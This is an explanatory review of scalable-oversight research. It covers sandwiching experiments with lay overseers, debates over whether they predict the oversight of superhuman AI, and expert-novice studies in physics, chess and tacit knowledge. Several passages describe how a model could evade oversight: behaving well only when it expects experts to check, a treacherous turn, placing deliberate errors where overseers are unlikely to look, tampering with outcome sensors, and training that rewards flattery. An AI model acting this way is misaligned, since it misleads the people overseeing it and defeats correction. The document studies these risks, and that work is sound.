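# Lay overseers judging expert-level tasks as a stand-in for humans overseeing superhuman AI

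## Why untrained people stand in for humans overseeing superhuman AI

Lay oversight experiments test whether people can supervise an AI system in a field they know little about. In the usual example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on far more medical text than they have ever read. They can question the model, reword their questions, ask for its reasons, compare its answers, or train it further, but they can't consult doctors or the medical literature. Once they believe the model gives good advice, doctors grade its advice.

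*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of people without medical training seeking medical advice from a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Such a model's training text includes more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with outdated and debunked studies and a good deal of uninformed social media. The model can probably give good advice, but may not do so in response to a plain question. The participants could ask each question in many ways and accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-looking evidence. This would filter out some mistakes, but not those the model repeats every time, which people without medical training cannot easily notice.

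### The problem behind the experiment

Everyone may eventually be in a position like the participants', supervising AI that is better at the task than they are. Scalable oversight means supervising AI reliably even then. The supervision can be labels, reward signals or written critiques, and Bowman and colleagues want it to keep working on models that know things people do not, including models that deliberately mislead people.

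The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted a little. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term for making good use of limited human oversight during training, a definition that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives alongside the later one. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest supervising a very large number of outputs. An overseer who can judge any single answer but has too many to judge needs more time or more colleagues, but these may not help an overseer who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Lay oversight experiments try to reproduce this second difficulty.

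Whether humans can oversee superhuman AI matters because current training methods rely on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training then pushes the model towards outputs like those they rated highly. Jain and colleagues warn that if the raters can no longer judge the work, this process rewards answers that merely look good, such as misleading claims or flattery. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives the same warning about models that begin to surpass their supervisors. Researchers have proposed several remedies, most of which use AI to help the human judge, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production. The evidence on how well these remedies work comes from experiments.

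To test a method of oversight, researchers must compare the overseer's verdict with the truth. They cannot do this in the most relevant case, when the AI exceeds every human expert, because nobody can independently say what the truth is. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes this problem for debate, a set-up in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Irving and Askell wanted to use debate on questions with no other source of truth, since developers who had one would train on it. Without such a source, however, they could not measure whether debate had led the judge to the right answer.

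A computer can check a formal proof, and a test suite can check much of what a program does, even when a superhuman AI wrote them. Oversight is harder for what *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, though people may still judge it well. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, without being able to define what makes it one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically wrong. One such task, which worries these researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is deciding what a collection of safety experiments implies about how a more advanced system will behave.

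A reviewer's approval on such a task does not show that the answer is correct, so it cannot be used to score the answer. Waiting for events to expose an error is a poor alternative. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judge cannot. Two experts in a field such as physics or law would argue before a layperson, one for the agreed answer and one for a false answer. The false answer has to be plausible, or the honest side could win just because the other answer is obviously wrong. The judge also needs some facts to check, since a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would test nothing. The experimenters know who is right, so they can count how often the layperson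 picks the honest side.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra turned this idea into a general method in 2021. She suggested finding a task at which an existing model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then helping the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. For instance, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, or people who speak only English might supervise a translation from French. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the idea from Irving and Askell through Cotra to the first test by Bowman and colleagues.

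Bowman and colleagues made the recipe into an experimental protocol with three roles.

- The non-expert participants understand what the task is and want it done well. They lack some knowledge or skill without which they can neither do it reliably nor supervise a model doing it.
- The model has most or all of the knowledge the task requires, but does not reliably put it to use.
- The expert evaluators can judge the work and do so in good faith. Their judgement marks the upper limit on the quality of supervision available in the experiment.

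The description of the model depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. In that paper, a model is capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as a few worked examples in the prompt or further training on a moderate amount of good data, gets it to perform well. It is misaligned on the task if it is capable but still performs poorly when someone just asks. The medical experiment therefore needs a model that has medical knowledge for the participants to draw out but doesn't already give excellent advice to anyone who asks.

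The design depends on experts giving no help before the final scoring. This rule also covers anything they have already written, so participants in the medical case may not open a textbook. People overseeing a system that exceeds every expert will have no such textbook. If participants get expert knowledge before the final scoring, for example from examples that doctors have labelled, they have a resource that the overseers they stand in for would lack.

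The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the participants try an approach, look at how the model behaves, and adjust until they are convinced that the model does the task properly. Nobody tells them whether they are right, so the experiment also tests their decision to stop. In the outer loop, the experts review the model and compare it with one aligned under their own careful supervision.

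The researchers run the outer loop. If the doctors find that the participants' model gives good advice about colds but dangerous advice about drug doses, the researchers revise the oversight technique and start another inner loop. After enough rounds, they should be able to say whether any technique of that type is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often these techniques fail and how much harm the failures would do. Bowman and colleagues want a technique that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. The experts' marks would then be unnecessary, and no one could provide them for models that surpass the best experts.

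Their own first experiment, in which people with a model's help outscored both the model and unaided people, was much simpler than this. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and multiple-choice tests with existing answer keys replaced the expert evaluators. The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question. They concede that this removed one of the main difficulties, which is having to work out on your own when a method is reliable enough to use.

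Experiments still use the full three-part arrangement. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user with too little software expertise or attention tries to get a strong model to write a product requirements document that matches what the user wants, and an expert evaluates the document. Suitable tasks are getting harder to find because the experts have to be better than the model, and models already rival the best humans on tasks with checkable answers, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

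### Answering, judging and labelling

"Overseeing" covers at least three activities, and studies of lay oversight mix them freely.

A lay overseer may answer a question with a model's help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial similar to the opening example. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Some discussed their scenario with one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers scored these final answers against the doctors'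 reference answers, regardless of what the model had told the participants.

A lay overseer may instead judge a finished answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had put to an online health service. Four practising physicians marked the accuracy of each answer as yes, maybe or no. The researchers then selected 30 high-accuracy answers and 30 low-accuracy ones, and added 30 written by doctors. Members of the public read a selection of these and rated how valid, trustworthy and complete each one seemed, without talking to the model or working anything out themselves. This setup can test whether lay readers' ratings distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

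The overseer may instead supply labels for training. This task can look the same as judging a finished answer, but training adjusts the model to fit thousands of these verdicts. Scattered errors may partly cancel out, but errors that all the labellers share will not, and the model can learn to make the mistakes they miss. The direction of an error also matters. Elasky and colleagues distinguish labelling for reward from helping a person or recovering a correct answer. They note that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Their judges were weaker AI models, but the asymmetry also holds for human labellers.

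Success at one of these activities is weak evidence about the others. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues could go wrong by leaving a symptom out of the conversation. Readers in the study by Shekar and colleagues had the whole question on the page, but they couldn't ask a follow-up question that might have exposed a bad answer. Even experiments called sandwiching don't all measure the same thing. In Cotra's original proposal, which was mostly about training, the less capable group had to produce a better model. Bowman and colleagues, reasonably for a first experiment, kept the model unchanged and let participants only talk to it, so they tested how well people answer questions with help.

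### The expertise gap and the kinds of overseer

The expertise gap is the difference between what experts and a given group of overseers can do on the same task without AI help. Unassisted accuracy, the share of questions a person gets right without a model, is the usual measure for the overseers. Researchers can then report how much of the gap a model's help closes:

share of the gap closed = (assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy) ÷ (expert accuracy − unassisted accuracy)

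In a hypothetical example, laypeople answer 40% of a set of medical questions correctly alone and 60% with a model's help, while doctors answer 90% correctly. The model's help closes 20 points of the 50-point gap between laypeople and doctors, or 40% of it.

The fraction is useful for comparing tasks of different difficulty, but it can mislead. If laypeople score 80% alone and 82% with help, and experts score 84%, the help has closed half the gap, which on a 100-question test is two more correct answers. The formula also leaves out how well the model does by itself. Suppose that in the medical example the model alone scores 80%. Someone who copied every answer without reading it would close 80% of the gap, twice as much as the people who tried to think the questions through. Adopting the model's answer because one cannot judge it oneself is called deference, and it is not oversight, even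 though it scores well as long as the model is usually right.

The size of the gap depends heavily on who the overseers are, and "non-expert" is a loose term. A layperson has no training in the field. Bean and colleagues balanced their groups to resemble the UK's adult population, which is about as close to the general public as this kind of study gets.

A crowdworker is someone hired through an online platform or a labelling firm to do small pieces of paid work, whatever their expertise. Jain and colleagues recruited people on the platform Prolific to check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through the firm Surge AI and left two out of the results because they did too well without the model to count as non-experts. For training labels, developers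 increasingly hire specialists. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters now place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI laboratories to teach and grade models.

An adjacent-field expert has advanced training, but in a different field from the task. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was tested on such people. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls them "highly skilled non-expert validators" and reports that they spent over half an hour on an average question with free use of the web. They know how to search, read a technical source and distrust an easy answer, which makes them a demanding test but rather unrepresentative of the public. They may also become a common kind of overseer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) observes that experts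 specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, and that a specialist who cannot identify the right answer can often still rule out wrong ones. For example, a cardiologist might not know what is causing a patient's symptoms but be sure that it is not the heart.

A trainee has had part of an expert's training in the field. Trainees know the vocabulary and many of the common mistakes, so the gap between them and experts is narrower than the gap between laypeople and experts, and probably different in kind. Whether someone counts as a trainee depends as much on the task as on the person. A third-year medical student is a trainee when the model is reading an electrocardiogram but a layperson when it is drafting a lease.

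## The arguments for and against the comparison

Doctors can tell whether a layperson judged a medical model's answers well. Experiments can't include AI whose answers no doctor can check, so extending their results to such AI requires an argument. Cotra gave such an argument in an appendix to her 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*.

### The continuity argument

In 2021 language models gave better advice than some people, but not better than everyone, which is why sandwiching was possible. Cotra asked what would happen once a model beat all humans at a fuzzy task such as picking stocks. Her starting assumption was that methods that had worked in sandwiching experiments would have a good chance of continuing to work. Her reasoning comes to this:

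1. A method helps less capable people reproduce the judgements of more capable people.
2. It works in several fields.
3. It works for people at several levels of ability.
4. It makes no use of what the more capable people know.
5. Nothing the method depends on changes when the model goes from slightly less capable than the best humans to slightly more capable.
6. The method will therefore probably keep working just past the level of the best humans.

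Cotra made the point about the model's small step more cautiously, writing that there is "no particular reason" to expect failure there. If that is right, researchers could do most of the development while experts can still check the results. She guessed that the methods would combine several kinds of help. Models might explain technical terms or summarise papers, many people might each take a piece of the problem, and the workers might get better training, none of which is specific to medicine or law.

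Lay overseers could succeed in a single field because of something particular to it. For example, laypeople have bodies and some experience of illness, which might help them oversee a medical model but would not help with tax law. Success in medicine, law, physics and programming would rule out most such explanations. However, experimenters need reference answers, so they can only choose fields in which experts exist and mostly agree. Deciding whether a new AI system is safe does not meet that condition, and testing more fields that do would not remove this difference.

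The comparison depends more on whether a method works for overseers of different abilities. If school leavers, science graduates and junior doctors can all use it to reach the best doctor's judgement, the overseer's expertise seems to matter little, and the best doctor should be able to use the same method on a slightly better model. But a method could help at every level and still help less as the gap between overseer and expert widens. If it closed 90% of that gap for medical students, 60% for biology graduates and 20% for laypeople, that would be a bad sign for overseeing a model far ahead of everyone.

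Experimenters also widen the gap between overseer and model by recruiting overseers who know less, whereas in future the gap will widen because models get better. Textbooks contain the knowledge a layperson lacks, and the model's training text includes many of them. A doctor overseeing a superhuman model may lack knowledge that no human has ever explained. Two gaps of the same size on a test could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to bridge.

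The comparison requires keeping the experts' knowledge out of the experiment. This is difficult with a commercial model, which may already reflect the judgement of specialists hired to train it. One commenter on Cotra's post predicted that many readers would miss this requirement, and Cotra agreed that she should have stressed it more.

Expert knowledge can also enter the experiment through the researchers, who revise their method whenever experts give its results low marks. With enough revisions, a useless method will pass by luck. If twenty useless methods each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

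Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion covers only a small step. To reach far more capable AI, someone would have to repeat that step many times, without human experts to confirm that each repetition had gone well. Cotra suggested three partial checks for this stage.

One test is to give experts and ordinary people the same help. Top hedge fund analysts and members of the public would each use the best available tools to train a stock-picking model. If the oversight method makes the overseer's expertise irrelevant, the two models should behave alike. That result would be encouraging, but both groups could still share an error, especially one that came from the tools.

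Researchers could also use hindsight, comparing the analysts' model with one trained on how the stocks performed over a year. This only works where outcomes arrive fairly soon and people can measure them. Cotra called it "scary" to rely entirely on outcomes, because a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the cameras and sensors that record them.

More speculatively, she suggested building tools to examine a model's internal workings. Researchers could first try them on AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any human. If the tools taught professional players something new about Go, analysts might later use them to judge whether a stock-picking model was making the best picks it could.

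### Easy-to-fool and hard-to-fool people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of Cotra's post in March 2021. He described the problem as how people can use a capable system without being fooled by it. Any given person will find some wrong answers convincing, and a system that searches for answers people approve of may find those answers. More capable systems are better at this search.

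As a test, Yudkowsky suggested building a system that does not fool easily fooled people while it is still too weak to fool people who are harder to fool, who can then check the results. For example, a layperson might accept a confident recommendation of antibiotics for a cold, but a doctor would not. If a method keeps such answers from fooling laypeople, doctors can confirm that it worked.

This changes what a good experiment looks like. Researchers following Cotra's description might mainly measure how much of the model's knowledge the laypeople drew out, while those following Yudkowsky's would also count the convincing wrong answers that the laypeople accepted. A model that makes only obvious mistakes would be an easy test for its overseers, however much it knew.

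Under Yudkowsky's conditions, researchers must not try too many times or use too capable a system, and the system must not predict that hard-to-fool people will check its answers. A system that predicted doctors would check its advice could give laypeople sound advice during the experiment and mislead them afterwards. The doctors would rate it highly, but their ratings would reflect only how it behaves when doctors are going to check.

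The condition was probably easy to meet with GPT-3. It may be harder to meet with later models, because their training text can include published descriptions of sandwiching. A model trained on such text might anticipate the second check even if no one tells it about it.

Yudkowsky responded more sharply to Cotra's appendix, asking whether a method that had worked on an AI unable to model human psychology in detail would work on one that could. He added that it might also fail under stronger optimisation, meaning a more powerful search for answers that score well, or in a world that the AI had changed. He did not dismiss the experiments, but wanted researchers who reported success to list perhaps five conditions that had held in the experiment and might be necessary for the method to work.

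Cotra accepted part of this worry. She was very uncertain how much such work would help with a "treacherous turn", in which a model acts helpfully because it recognises that it is in training, and later causes serious harm. She expected milder versions to appear first, in models too weak to do catastrophic damage, and hoped researchers could study them there.

### The client and the lawyer

Another objection is that people have long faced this problem. In the comments on her post, Cotra said that little effort had gone into sandwiching and that nobody knew how hard it was. The commenter who had stressed the absence of experts replied that similar problems provided plenty of evidence.

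When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, the owner knows roughly what it should achieve but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants. The equivalent of sandwiching is getting this pair to produce a contract as good as one from a business owner who is also a legal expert. The commenter argued that people have been trying to do this for centuries, and that the owner with legal expertise still usually gets a much better contract. The commenter had seen the same thing with product designers who cannot program and with customers taking out mortgages, even when the salesman meant well.

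Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. Few owners have a year to spare, but AI might provide the equivalent. Cotra pointed to a proposal called HCH as a way to get the benefits of a person thinking for a very long time. In *Humans consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano imagines a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too, so every answer can draw on further answers. This is in effect a vast bureaucracy of Hughs, each of whom thinks briefly and passes parts of the problem to others.

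Cotra illustrated the idea with the example of buying a house. A buyer might be open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and care about safety, prices and having shops within walking distance. Many copies of the buyer could each check one feature of one neighbourhood. Other copies would combine these reports into a verdict on each neighbourhood, then compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

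House-hunting divides up unusually well, because a copy can check how safe one street is without knowing the price of a house on another. Contracts are harder to divide. A clause that limits liability may look harmless until someone reads it with an insurance clause forty pages later, and an owner who knows no law would not know to have anyone compare them. Cotra acknowledged that HCH might not work out, and Christiano, who hoped it would match the results of long thought, also said that nobody knew whether it would.

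The comparison with lawyers makes AI oversight look harder than it is in one respect. An overseer can ask a model the same question a hundred times without it remembering its earlier answers, set two identical copies against each other, and retrain the model. A client can't do any of this with a lawyer. The comparison also makes oversight look too easy, because clients can rely on other legal experts to give second opinions and to punish bad lawyers through professional bodies and courts. Overseers of AI that exceeds every expert would have no equivalent help.

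The commenter gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve the sandwiching problem across fields without major conceptual progress, but still thought attempts were worthwhile because their failures might lead to that progress. The lawyer example is a reason to doubt that oversight can close the whole gap, but it is weaker evidence that oversight achieves nothing, since most clients are better off with a lawyer than without one.

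### Questions without agreed standards

A sandwiching experiment on medical advice may also make overseeing superhuman AI look easier than it is. Another commenter on Cotra's post pointed out that people mostly agree on what counts as good medical advice. They want to recover, avoid side effects and not spend too much. They agree far less about harder questions of value, and the experiment doesn't test oversight on those questions.

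Suppose that crowdworkers on average oppose abortion and the chosen moral experts on average support abortion rights. An experimenter who scored the crowdworkers' model against the experts' answers would count disagreements as errors, even if neither group had made a mistake. A method would then "succeed" by getting the crowdworkers to train a model that contradicts their own values.

The commenter who raised the lawyer example thought the objection about values mattered little for avoiding catastrophe, because the values that matter most there are so widely shared that people rarely state them. Someone who asks an AI to design a fusion power plant probably also wants a design that nobody can easily turn into a bomb, but may not think to ask. An expert could reveal this gap in knowledge. The objection is still important for anyone who wants to use AI to advise on policy or ethics, where using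 any group's answers as the reference would beg the question.

At the other extreme, some problems have solutions that almost anyone can recognise as successful. A commenter gave the example of a room-temperature superconductor, which is very hard to discover but can be tested in a laboratory. Lay oversight experiments are most informative between these extremes, on questions that have right answers laypeople cannot recognise for themselves.

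### How a novice can choose between experts

Philosophers studied a version of this problem before language models existed. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably decide between two experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to settle the matter. Goldman identified five sources of evidence that might help:

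- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other
- whether other experts agree
- what people qualified to assess the experts think of them, including their formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman thought the novice's position was often daunting but not always hopeless. An overseer of AI is often worse off, with a single model and no rival to contradict it. Debate is partly an attempt to provide such a rival.

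A track record is probably the most useful of these sources for judging a model. In Goldman's example, a novice cannot predict an eclipse but can see on the day whether the astronomer's prediction was right. Models can easily make thousands of predictions, so such a record could grow quickly. An overseer would learn less from it about a new version of the model, or about questions whose answers never become known. A model that behaved well only while people were checking could also build an excellent record.

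An expert's arguments can help a novice when they lead to something the novice can check, such as a sum or a quoted passage. More often, the premises are themselves specialist claims, and the novice can only judge how the experts argue, for instance by noticing which one leaves objections unanswered. Goldman warned that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since coached witnesses can give them too. Language models likewise write fluently whether or not they are right. Research on jurors has tested how well laypeople judge experts.

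Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if the experts are not independent. Goldman compared such experts to a guru and followers who repeat whatever the guru believes. Suppose a novice has no idea of the answer to a yes-or-no question and hears one from a source that is right 80% of the time. The novice should be 80% confident in that answer. Agreement from a second source of the same quality should raise confidence to about 94% if its errors are independent, but leave it at 80% if it only copies the first.

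Copies of one model are much like the guru's followers. Models from different companies should be more independent, but their training texts overlap, so they can make the same mistakes.

The closest thing a model has to a medical licence is its test scores. People who know the answers mark these tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the model does tasks that no human can mark. In a sandwiching experiment, telling participants that the model scores 90% on medical exams would give them expert help and encourage them to defer to the model. But withholding the score removes a clue that many real users have.

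Interests are the hardest to assess. A novice may learn that a tobacco company pays one of the experts and discount that expert's claims about smoking. A model has no salary, but its developer has commercial interests, and its training may have given it a tendency to please. Overseers are partly there to find out whether it also has aims of its own. Comparing two copies of the model would not help, because they would have the same bias.

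### Five assumptions

Using laypeople's judgments of expert-level tasks as evidence about overseeing superhuman AI requires at least five assumptions, some of which are easier to test by experiment than others.

Experimenters who use lay overseers assume that experts can score the results correctly. When a model correctly answers a question that the experts got wrong, an overseer who accepts its answer is marked wrong. As models approach expert level, a growing share of the overseers' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the answer key.

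They also assume that someone can teach the missing knowledge in human terms. A model can explain to a layperson what a blood test measures and why a high reading is worrying. It may be much harder to convey what an experienced radiologist sees in a scan, because radiologists rely partly on tacit knowledge that they cannot fully put into words. There may be no explanation to give for superhuman skill. Cotra noted that AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not even reliably recognise as good.

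In most of these experiments, the gap between laypeople and experts is in knowledge rather than reasoning ability. The laypeople may be as clever as the doctors, and could have become doctors with ten years of training. Facts and explanations can close much of this gap, but they would help less against an AI whose arguments were too long or intricate for any human to follow. One commenter suggested creating non-experts by giving capable people too little time or withholding some of the facts. This is convenient, but it moves the experiment further from testing a gap in reasoning. Elasky and colleagues came closer to testing one by using a weaker AI model as the judge, but this removes the human from the experiment.

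The comparison also requires that the model not be trying to mislead its judge. Cotra described GPT-3 as playing an improvisation game in which it pretended to be a random internet user. Its bad medical advice came from imitation, so similar errors would appear on topics that people online often get wrong. A deceptive model could make as few errors as GPT-3 but put them where its overseers were least likely to look. Instructing a model to defend false answers is a useful test of whether people can resist persuasion, but it does not show whether they would notice a model that chose for itself when to deceive them.

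Finally, the comparison holds only if findings from a small gap in ability between overseer and AI carry over to a larger one. Researchers can test part of this by asking experts to check AI that is stronger than they are. Success with a small gap should not change the minds of people who think oversight will fail only after AI passes every human by much, since they already expect it to work before then. A method that fails even with laypeople and a model below expert level would give both these people and those who expect oversight to keep working a reason to doubt it.

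## How experts and novices understand the same problem

Experts know more than novices, and they also understand a problem differently from the moment they read it. Psychologists call a person's mental model of a problem a problem representation. It includes what the person thinks the problem is about, which details matter and what kind of method fits. A novice with the wrong representation may know the formula that solves a problem and still not think of using it.

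### Sorting physics problems

The best-known evidence for this comes from Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*. They gave 24 textbook mechanics problems, each on its own card, to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The students had to group problems that they would solve in similar ways, without pencil or paper to work out the solutions first.

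The undergraduates sorted the problems by surface features, such as the objects in a problem, the physics terms in its text or the way its parts were arranged. All eight paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students sorted the problems by the law they would use to solve each one, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. Six of the eight paired two energy problems that had little in common in their wording, their diagrams or even the look of their equations. The doctoral students made 8.4 piles on average and the undergraduates 8.6, and each group largely reproduced its own piles when it sorted the cards again.

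The doctoral students were also slower on the first sort, taking about 45 seconds per problem compared with the undergraduates' 30. Chi and colleagues suggest this may be because the doctoral students had to analyse a problem more deeply before they could tell which law governed it.

In textbook problems, the same objects tend to appear with the same physical laws, so the researchers used a second set of 20 problems that varied the pairings. Two of these problems have the same text except for the final question. In both, a man lowers himself to the ground by holding a rope that runs over a massless, frictionless pulley to a lighter block. The solver has to find the tension in the rope in one version and the man's speed when he hits the ground in the other.

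To see the difference, suppose that the man weighs 90 kg and the block 60 kg, that he starts at rest four metres up, and that gravity is 10 m/s². Tension is a force acting at each moment, so the first version calls for Newton's second law, applied to the man and the block separately. If T is the tension and a is the acceleration they share:

man: 900 − T = 90a

block: T − 600 = 60a

Adding the two equations gives 300 = 150a. The acceleration is therefore 2 m/s², and the tension is 720 newtons.

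The second version compares the start of the fall with its end, which makes conservation of energy the quicker method. The man drops four metres while the block rises four, so together they lose (90 − 60) × 10 × 4 = 1,200 joules of gravitational energy. This turns into energy of motion:

½ × 150 × v² = 1,200

The man lands at 4 m/s. An energy balance for the man and block together gives this speed but not the tension, because the rope only transfers energy from one to the other. The speed can also be calculated from the forces by first finding the acceleration. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their problems can be solved either way, and they classified those under the principle that gave the simpler solution.

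A student who had taken one mechanics course put two force problems and two energy problems in one pile and labelled it "Always a block of some mass hanging down". A physics professor sorted the problems by physical law and disagreed with the researchers about only one. A fourth-year physics undergraduate came between the two. He recognised force problems but kept separate piles for those with pulleys, springs and inclined planes.

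The student with one course also labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because their text was about energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A mistake like this can give a wrong answer even when the algebra is correct. For example, if a 1 kg lump of clay moving at 4 m/s hits a stationary 3 kg block on a smooth surface and sticks to it, momentum stays the same, so 1 × 4 = 4v, and the two move off together at 1 m/s. Someone who assumes that energy of motion stays the same will instead write ½ × 1 × 4² = ½ × 4 × v² and get 2 m/s. This is twice the correct speed, because squashing the clay used up three-quarters of the energy of motion.

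Chi and colleagues also gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about problems of a given type. On inclined planes, one novice fully described the angle, the block, its mass and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. An expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, and said when each applies. The researchers rewrote these answers as if-then rules. One expert's rules included "if the plane is smooth, use conservation of mechanical energy". Several of the novice's rules had a condition but no action, because he knew, for example, that it mattered whether the block was at rest, but not what to do about it.

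When eight novices and eight experts (graduate students) circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, they chose largely the same ones, but the experts inferred more from them. On reading that a block falls from a height onto a spring, an expert might infer a "before and after" situation with no energy lost to friction. Neither is stated directly in the problem, and together they point to conservation of energy.

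Later studies found a less clear-cut difference between experts and novices. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked experts whether two problems had similar solutions. The experts relied mainly on underlying principles, but misleading surface similarities clearly hurt their performance too. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, gave a sorting task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each, and found that beginners varied a good deal more than the original study suggests. Chi and colleagues had only eight people in each group for the first sort, and one to four for most of the detailed comparisons. Their finding that experts tend to see principles first probably holds, but novices differ considerably in how they sort problems.

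### Remembering chess positions

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered no more moves than weaker players did. Masters quickly came up with good moves to examine, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones. Masters could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds. Researchers can test what experts see in a position by scrambling the board.

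Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They used positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. After one five-second look, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. The master's advantage therefore did not come from a better general memory.

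Chase and Simon's explanation was chunking. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but an item can be a single piece or a familiar group of pieces. To find these groups, they timed the gaps between placements as players rebuilt a position. Consecutive pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related, for example because one defended the other or stood next to it. Pieces separated by longer pauses tended to be related about as often as chance would predict. When the players copied a board in plain view, the pieces they placed after a single glance formed similar groups.

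More than three-quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types: chains of pawns, the usual defensive arrangements around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. The first chunk he recalled from a middle-game position contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.4 for the beginner. He was not just remembering whole games, since in a further test he recognised four of nine positions but recalled them hardly better than the rest (83% of pieces against 79%).

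Chunk size explains only part of the master's advantage, because the master also recalled more chunks, averaging 7.7 per middle-game position compared with 5.7 for the amateur and 5.3 for the beginner. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might have organised chunks into larger structures, or worked out where some pieces ought to be.

Chase and Simon's result on random boards also needed correcting. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* reports that stronger players keep an advantage on these boards, though a much smaller one than on real positions. This fits the theory fairly well, since a random board will contain a few familiar patterns by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will find more of them. Chase and Simon tested one player at each level on only a few random boards, so they could easily have missed a small difference.

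### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

A master could write down some of these patterns for a beginner, but probably not all of them, and he probably couldn't explain how he notices them so fast. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, called such knowledge tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others without being able to say how.

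In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi used the example of riding a bicycle. Cyclists who begin to fall to one side steer towards that side. A physicist can state the rule they follow, which is that for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride.

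Polanyi attributed this to how skilled people direct their attention. Someone hammering a nail relies on the feel of the handle but attends to the nail. Skilled people rely on many such details without attending to them, so they have trouble listing them. Switching attention to the details can disrupt the skill, as when a pianist starts thinking about individual fingers.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how this kind of knowledge spreads among scientists. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

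None of the scientists Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Even this did not always work the first time. Twice, scientists told Collins that they had failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Another group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

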